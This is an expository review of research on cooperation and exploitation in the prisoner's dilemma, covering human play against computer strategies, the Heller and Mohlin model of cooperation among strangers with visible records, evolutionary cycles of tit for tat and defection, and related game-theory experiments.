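Knowing the rule made the students more sensitive to the length of the game. Compared with people playing each other, they defected more when another round was unlikely and cooperated more when it was likely. This is consistent with a known threat deterring defection only when there is enough time to carry it out. The comparison isn't exact, because the students may have felt freer to defect against a computer than against a person.

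Few participants played the best reply consistently, even though it was the same in every round of a game. Only 2 per cent of the students and 1 per cent of the online workers made no mistakes in their 48 choices. Among another group of students, who played in person and mostly faced higher values of δ, 3 per cent made none.

The most common mistake was to cooperate too much. The students should have cooperated in the first round of 8 games, but they averaged between 11 and 12. At a δ of 0.4, more than half cooperated. Kindness can hardly explain this, since they knew their partner was a computer, nor can fear of being exploited, since they could see its next move. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who don't work out the best reply fall back on habits from everyday life, where cooperation usually pays. Consistent with this, participants who described themselves as patient cooperated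 more, but only if they had done poorly on a test of careful reasoning.

About half of the participants also cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. This can never help against grim trigger, which never cooperates again once the other player has defected. They may have hoped to regain its cooperation, as they could have with tit for tat.

Many participants tried a subtler way to exploit the computer. They cooperated at first, then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. If they were right, they got 120 points instead of 75, and the computer couldn't retaliate. But the chance of another round (δ) was the same after every round, so they had no basis for guessing. At a δ of 0.7, a player who defects now and in every later round expects 190 points, compared with 250 if she keeps cooperating. Participants made this mistake more often as they gained experience.

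### Resisting an extorter

Participants usually have to learn a partner's rule by playing. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers didn't tell the students that they were facing a program or how many rounds they would play.

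Two of the programs were extorters of the kind Press and Dyson had described. Measured above the payoff for mutual defection, one was built to gain 3 times as much as its partner, and the other 1.5 times as much. The remaining two programs used the related generous strategies, which favour the partner. A student could earn most against any of the four by always cooperating. If the students had done so, the extorters would have earned more than the generous programs.

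The extorters outscored the students they played. The harsher one earned about 19 cents a round while its partners earned about 13. But both generous programs earned about 24 cents, because students cooperated with them in 68 per cent of rounds and with the extorters in only 34 per cent. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

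Refusing to cooperate cost the students money too. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the harsher extorter lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the extorter's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard refusing to cooperate as a form of punishment. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. In *Extortioners are only temporarily successful, game theory experiment demonstrates* (2014), Milinski said that many students had come to hate their unknown opponent.

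Students' tendency to copy the program's last move could explain part of the difference more simply. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. The extorters always opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, while the generous programs always opened by cooperating. A student who used tit for tat would have cooperated with a generous program throughout, but would eventually have become stuck in mutual defection with an extorter, even if she hadn't noticed that its demands were unfair. The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating increased their payoffs. This would fit the longer laboratory games mentioned earlier, in which extortion could do better than generosity.

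Unlike Press and Dyson's simulated partner, most of these students didn't keep adapting to raise their own scores. They were conditional cooperators, which protected them from the worst of the extortion but lost them some points.

People with more power can successfully extort the other player. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position used it to extort. They earned 27 cents a round and their partners earned 16, while the stronger players who didn't extort and their partners each earned 22. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people tried to extort in several settings but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other settings, their attempts made cooperation break down.

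In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who behaved like extorters didn't become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. The 2014 article had suggested that a real extorter, unlike a program, would probably give in. The extorters earned less from the game than generous players did, and came out ahead only because the experimenters had added a €10 bonus for being competitive.

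### When both players want the same thing

If neither player can gain by letting the other down, people make themselves predictable on purpose. Woźniak and Knoblich (2022), in *Communication and action predictability*, had 20 pairs play a cooperative version of rock–paper–scissors. Both players got 2 points if they chose the same object and nothing if they didn't. The players couldn't communicate, and in each round the computer blocked one object at random for each player, so a pair couldn't choose rock every time.

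Their best strategy was to settle on a favourite and a substitute, such as rock whenever possible and paper otherwise. If both players always follow this rule, they match in five rounds out of nine, compared with one in three if they choose at random. Most participants said they had tried something like it, though many weren't consistent. Their choices were more predictable than when the same pairs played a competitive version, and they won more often. Within the cooperative game, more predictable players succeeded more often.

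In a separate experiment, pairs who could talk freely did not try to be predictable. They could tell each other what they would choose, and neither had any reason to lie.

Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, the rock–paper–scissors game never rewards a player for letting down a partner whose move she foresees, so it shows how predictability helps people coordinate but not whether they would exploit it.

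### How much defection is exploitation?

Some people defect in a prisoner's dilemma to exploit the other player, while others expect the other player to defect and only want to avoid getting nothing. Karpus and colleagues asked participants what they expected the other player to do, so their figures can be used to estimate how many defected for each reason.

| Players and their partners | Defected while expecting cooperation | Defected while expecting defection |
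|---|---|---|
| **United States, human partner** | 17% | 34% |
| **United States, AI partner** | 23% | 41% |
| **Japan, human partner** | 13% | 46% |
| **Japan, AI partner** | 14% | 44% |

In every group, most defectors expected their partner to defect too. Between about a fifth and two fifths of defectors were exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate. If an experiment doesn't record expectations, a low rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether people exploit those they can predict.

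The stronger evidence comes from people who knew that their partner had cooperated. Xin and colleagues' students defected against 70 per cent of known cooperators, and Americans kept everything for themselves in two thirds of the cases where an AI system had trusted them. Participants who defected against grim trigger in the first round exploited it when δ was low, but when δ was high they lost more by defecting than they gained. The students who stopped cooperating with an extorter gave up money to deny their partner a larger share, so they were not exploiting a cooperator.

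## Does predictable cooperation help or harm a whole population?

A buyer may deal with a seller only once, but he can first ask how she treated a few earlier customers. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) shows when a population of such strangers can keep cooperating.

In their model, each player meets a new partner in every round, and the two play one simultaneous prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each player sees a small random sample of the partner's past moves against other people. Nearly all players are normal, meaning they follow whichever rule gives them the highest long-run payoff. A small share are *committed agents*, who follow a fixed rule whatever payoff it gives them. The model includes them because some people in any large population will be confused, have unusual tastes or misjudge what others are doing.

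Because of the committed agents, a partner who has often defected is more likely to defect again. If everyone followed the same rule, his past defections would not help predict his next move.

Their presence also undermines two earlier explanations of cooperation among strangers. In one, each player cooperates until somebody defects against her and then defects forever, so people cooperate for fear of starting an epidemic of defection. But one person who always defects will start the epidemic anyway. In the other, players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to reward or punish a partner as his record deserves. But players are generally no longer indifferent once records help predict what partners will do.

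### Why a good record may not help

Heller and Mohlin rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. They write g for what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and l for what she loses by cooperating with a defector. In terms of the usual payoffs, g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Points gained by defecting against a cooperator | Points gained by defecting against a defector | g | l |
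|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4, 3, 1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

They call a dilemma *offensive* if g is greater than l, as in the standard game, and *defensive* if l is greater than g, as in the second game. They look for *perfect equilibria*, which are states that the population approaches as committed agents become rarer, where at every stage no normal player can gain by changing her rule.

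In an offensive game, the only perfect equilibrium is for everyone to defect, no matter how many past moves players can see. The proof assumes that the committed agents vary enough that some people defect more often than others.

When a player defects, later partners may see it and treat her worse. The effect on how they treat her is the same whoever she defected against, so if she is going to defect sometimes, she should do it where she gains most, which in the standard game is against the partners who seem most likely to cooperate. All normal players reason this way, so people with good records suffer at least as many defections as people with bad ones. Someone who always defects then does better than anyone who sometimes cooperates, because he gains points in each game by defecting and his partners treat him no worse.

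### When cooperation can last

In a defensive game, players gain most from defecting when their partner is likely to defect, so a good record protects a player. Heller and Mohlin proved that full cooperation can last in such games if players see at least two of their partner's past moves. There is essentially one way to sustain it. Everyone cooperates with a partner who shows no defections, only some players defect against a partner who shows one, and all normal players defect against a partner who shows two or more.

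This partial leniency is necessary. If nobody punished a single defection, a player could defect occasionally and usually go unpunished, because hardly any partner would see two of her defections. If everybody punished it and each player saw two of her partner's past moves, every defection would provoke two more on average, and cooperation would collapse.

Suppose players see two moves, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and −1, and the committed agents choose by tossing a coin. By Heller and Mohlin's formula, about 15 per cent of normal players must then punish a single defection. On average, two later partners see each defection, and each one who punishes it lowers the defector's payoff by 4 points, from 3 to −1. A defection therefore reduces the defector's later payoffs by a total of about 1.18 points.

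| Defections a player sees | Chance that her partner defects now | Points she gains now by defecting | Points she loses later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 1 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.18 |

A player should cooperate if she sees no defections in her partner's record and defect if she sees two. If she sees one, both moves are equally good, which is why normal players can differ. With the standard payoffs, however, she would gain 2 points by defecting against a partner with no recorded defections and 1.5 against a partner with two. Any later loss large enough to stop her defecting against the first would also stop her defecting against the second.

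A player who always defects does badly in the defensive game. All her partners see two defections, so normal players defect against her and she gets about 1 point a round instead of 3. The share of strict players, who punish single defections, also tends to move back toward 15 per cent. Below that share, they earn more than the lenient players, so others have a reason to copy them, and somewhat above it they earn less.

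If players see only one past move, a persistent defector looks the same as someone who has defected once, so lenient partners keep cooperating with him. Cooperation can then last only if g is less than 1, and whether it does also depends on how the committed agents behave. If these agents all behave alike in the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, cooperation can last only if they defect at least half the time against partners with a clean record.

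Even where cooperation can last, nothing guarantees that it will begin. Universal defection is a perfect equilibrium in every version of the model.

### What the record should show

With the standard payoffs, a player who punishes a defector damages her own record as much as if she had defected against a cooperator. Heller and Mohlin avoid this by showing later partners only how a player treated cooperators. Defecting against a likely defector then gains her about 1 point and does little harm to her reputation, while defecting against a cooperator gains her 2 points but may lead later partners to defect against her. If players see at least two of a partner's past games, this makes lasting cooperation possible in any prisoner's dilemma.

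They also considered two other kinds of record. One shows only whether each past game ended in mutual cooperation or in some kind of conflict. The other shows both players' moves.

| What players see of each past game | Can cooperation last with 5, 3, 1, 0? | With 4, 3, 1, −1? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's move | no | yes |
| Whether there was a conflict | no | yes |
| Both players' moves | no | yes |
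| The partner's move, but only if the other player cooperated | yes | yes |

A record of conflicts fails to sustain cooperation in the standard game because it also damages the victim's reputation. A player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 3 each time a later partner does the same to her. To deter her, every three defections must provoke at least two against her. But the conflicts appear on her victims' records too, so people defect against the victims just as often. Three defections lead to at least four more, and defection spreads. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −1, she gains only 1 point by defecting and loses 4 when someone defects against her. Far less punishment is then enough to deter her, and the conflicts die out.

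More generally, records of conflicts can support cooperation if g is less than (l + 1)/2, so they can work in some offensive games where records of the partner's moves alone do not. For example, if the temptation in the standard game were 4.2 instead of 5, g would be 0.6 and l would still be 0.5. People could then sustain cooperation even though they couldn't tell who had caused each conflict. When a player's partner defects, the game ends in conflict whatever the player does, so defecting too does no further damage to her record.

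Showing both moves doesn't help in the standard game because people have to punish very often to deter defection. As a result, someone who defected against a cooperator was probably a normal player punishing a bad record, whereas a mutual defection is more likely to have involved a committed agent. People therefore have more reason to distrust someone who defected against a defector than someone who cheated a cooperator, which is the opposite of what cooperation requires.

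Showing only how people treated cooperators doesn't sustain cooperation if the committed agents defect very often. It also requires somebody to establish who cooperated in each past game, which may take outsiders too much effort when both parties blame each other.

### How far the results reach

Players in the main model respond only to the number of defections they see, ignoring their own past and the order of their partner's moves. Heller and Mohlin also studied a more conventional repeated game without these restrictions, in which players see their partner's most recent moves. They proved that full cooperation is still impossible in offensive games, but suspected that partial cooperation might survive. In defensive games, a similar mixture of strictness and leniency still sustains cooperation if players are patient enough, though it may no longer be the only way to do so.

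The experimental evidence is thin. According to Heller and Mohlin, people in games where g equals l, or in similar games where only one player can help the other, typically cooperate 50 to 75 per cent of the time if they see three to six of their partner's past moves. Heller and Mohlin knew of only one experiment in which g and l differed. It used an offensive game, with g at 0.8 and l at 0.4, and people cooperated only 30 to 50 per cent of the time even though they saw ten past moves. This fits the theory, but other differences between the experiments could explain it.

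The theory also makes an unusual, testable prediction. Among strangers who see each other's records, cooperation should be easier if g is low and l is high, because people then have less reason to exploit cooperators and more reason to avoid defectors. When the same two people keep playing each other, cooperation is easier if both g and l are low.

### Cooperators who let defectors in

Heller and Mohlin's committed agents never change their rules. In evolutionary models, rules that earn more points become more common, and the spread of unconditional cooperation can remove the conditions that made it safe.

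Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a finite population in which each player always defects, always cooperates or uses tit for tat. They found that the population cycles from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. The total scores in a repeated game with the standard payoffs and an average of ten rounds help explain this cycle.

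| Player's rule | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone player using tit for tat does slightly worse than the defectors around her. But if chance raises the share of tit-for-tat players above one in 17, they do better than the defectors because they cooperate with each other, and they can take over. Once the defectors have gone, unconditional cooperators score as well as tit-for-tat players, so their share can grow by chance. When the share of unconditional cooperators exceeds four in nine, a new defector earns more on average than the 30 points the other players earn with each other, and defection spreads again.

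Unconditional cooperators do no harm while everyone cooperates, but each one who replaces a tit-for-tat player makes it easier for defectors to invade. They can also spread faster than they would by chance. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) gave tit for tat a small cost because it is more complicated, so unconditional cooperators do better whenever defectors are rare. For some combinations of this cost and the mutation rate, the population cycles indefinitely among tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and defection.

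Imhof and colleagues found that a population going through this cycle can spend almost all its time using tit for tat, even though always defecting is the only one of the three rules that scores higher against itself than any other rule scores against it. The pattern depends on which rules are available. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, allowed a wider mix of rules based on the previous round and found that cooperation could rise and fall irregularly as well as in regular cycles.

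A population can resist the drift towards unconditional cooperation if its members exploit unconditional cooperators, as players who use win-stay, lose-shift do. If such a player defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, she gets 5 points and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore score less than the others and remain rare. PrudentBot, which defects against programs that always cooperate, might protect a population of programs in the same way.

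### A minority that keeps cooperating

Conditional cooperators can support cooperation among people who would otherwise abandon it. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people recruited online played up to 400 games each over 20 weekdays. Each game lasted ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, so g and l were both 1.

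The players knew which round was last, so backward induction predicts that selfish players will learn to defect earlier and earlier. For about a week, many did. One player described cooperating at first, losing out to partners who defected in the final rounds, and then starting to defect in the tenth round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth. After the first week, the shift toward earlier defection almost stopped. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 per cent throughout the experiment.

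Mao and colleagues attributed this to 36 players, nearly 40 per cent of the total, who almost always cooperated until their partner defected. These *resilient cooperators* kept doing this even though they earned less than the other players on every day after the first. In effect they used grim trigger, so a partner could gain only by defecting in the last round.

The researchers simulated 100 players to see whether cooperation would last. Some were resilient cooperators, who never changed their rule. The others learned from their past opponents and tended to choose the rule with the highest expected payoff. Without any resilient cooperators, the learners ended up defecting from the first round. When 40 per cent of the players were resilient cooperators, most learners began to defect in one of the last three rounds, and cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. The learners abandoned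 cooperation completely only if resilient cooperators made up less than about 10 per cent of the population.

The payoffs explain this threshold. Suppose every selfish player defects from the first round, and one of them switches to cooperating until the tenth unless his partner defects first. He would get 52 points instead of 34 from a resilient cooperator, but 28 instead of 30 from another selfish player. Because he gains 18 points with a resilient partner and loses only 2 with a selfish one, the switch is worthwhile if more than one player in ten is resilient. If the other selfish players defect from the eighth round, 40 per cent resilient players is enough to make waiting until the tenth worthwhile.

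The resilient cooperators maintain this stability but score slightly less than the others. If they made up 40 per cent of the population and everyone else defected from the ninth round, they would average 46.4 points a game and the others 47.6. If everybody defected throughout, each player would get 30.

The simulation assumes that resilient cooperators never give up. Some players in the experiment did, so a one-day study would have overestimated how many were resilient. In an evolutionary model, resilient cooperators would also tend to become rarer, because they earn less than the people they support. Those in the experiment said their reasons for persisting included fairness, concern for others and the belief that cooperation would earn them more in the long run. They may also have guessed that they would meet the same people again, since each session had fewer than 60 players. It is unclear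 whether people would be as persistent in a population so large that they never met the same partner twice.

### Predictable partners and unpredictable games

Conditional cooperation may also depend on how quickly the population changes. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, simulated a grid of 1,024 players who each played the standard game repeatedly with their eight neighbours. Each player inherited four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Players with higher scores had more offspring, and mutations occasionally replaced one of the probabilities with a random number.

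Cooperation evolved when mutations were rare and few players died in each round, while defection evolved when mutations or deaths were frequent. In the cooperative populations, the typical player cooperated 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation but only 23 per cent after being exploited. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that a player can cooperate safely only if she is likely to keep meeting the kinds of partner her rule is adapted to. In support of this, players who could remember two rounds instead of one continued to cooperate at higher mutation rates.

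The simulations don't isolate the effect of predictability, though. More frequent deaths also give players less time to punish or reward each other, which would discourage cooperation even if they could predict their partners perfectly. So the results on mutation and memory are better evidence for the argument than the results on deaths.

Uncertainty about the game itself can have the opposite effect. Van den Berg and Wenseleers (2018), in *Uncertainty about social interactions leads to the evolution of social heuristics*, simulated players who faced many different games, each lasting ten rounds. Cooperating always gave the partner 2 points, but its effect on the cooperator ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1. On average, players cooperated 46 per cent of the time when they could judge this effect accurately and 87 per cent when they could hardly judge it at all.

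Players who could judge the payoffs evolved to cooperate only when doing so lowered their own payoff little or not at all. Those who couldn't judge them usually evolved to use grim trigger in every game, which suited the average game they faced. This made them easier to predict, because their partners didn't have to guess how they saw the payoffs to know how they would behave.

### Agreements with compensation

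People who can't rely on each other's character may agree in advance that anyone who defects against a cooperator must compensate her. Suppose the compensation is 2.5 points in the standard game. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 he would get by cooperating. If he cooperates and his partner defects, he gets 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 he would get by defecting too. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, so even two rivals would cooperate.

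The Anh Han and his co-authors modelled populations in which players can propose such agreements before they play. They found that a good deal of cooperation can evolve if the cost of arranging an agreement stays within certain limits, especially if the two parties share it. In the example, an agreement gains a player 2 points if she would otherwise face mutual defection, so arranging one benefits her if it costs her less than that. But if she bears the whole cost, partners who accept agreements and never propose them will do better than she does. Like unconditional cooperators among tit-for-tat players, they benefit from a safeguard that others maintain.

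Such agreements also need someone to enforce the compensation, but the ordinary prisoner's dilemma allows no such enforcer. Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen develop Frank's suggestion that moral feelings can do some of the enforcing. They argue that commitment can evolve in games where one player moves after the other, such as the trust game, even if the players never meet again.

### The freedom to walk away

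Cooperators may also protect themselves by refusing to play. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) studied this option in a group version of the dilemma. Each cooperator puts 1 point into a common fund, which the organisers multiply and divide equally among all participants, including defectors, who contribute nothing. *Loners* stay out and receive a small fixed payoff.

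Defectors do best when most people cooperate, but once most people defect, those who stay out do best. When most people stay out, the few who take part play in small groups, where cooperators can do better on average than defectors, so cooperation spreads again.

In any one group, a defector earns 1 point more than a cooperator, but cooperators can still earn more on average across the whole population. Hauert and colleagues give an example of two groups of ten, with payments into the fund multiplied by five. In the group with eight cooperators, each cooperator earns 3 points and each defector 4. In the group with two cooperators, each cooperator earns nothing and each defector 1. Across both groups, cooperators average 2.4 points and defectors 1.6, because eight of the ten cooperators are in the higher-earning group.

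Being free to stay out prevents permanent mutual defection, but it may not raise people's payoffs. In large populations where groups form at random and people copy others who do better, everyone's average payoff over the cycle is only what a loner gets. In the two-player version, an optional prisoner's dilemma, the multiplier has to be less than 2, so cooperation appears only in brief bursts between long periods in which most people stay out. Cooperators do better if people play only with their neighbours, because cooperators can then form clusters.

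These players decide whether to take part without knowing anything about the others. People who can leave a particular partner have a more precise defence. Heller and Mohlin describe a 1996 model by Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray, in which pairs stay together only if both want to. Normal players can sustain cooperation if a substantial share of the population always defects, because a player who cheats and loses a good partner then has to look for a new one among strangers, many of whom will defect.
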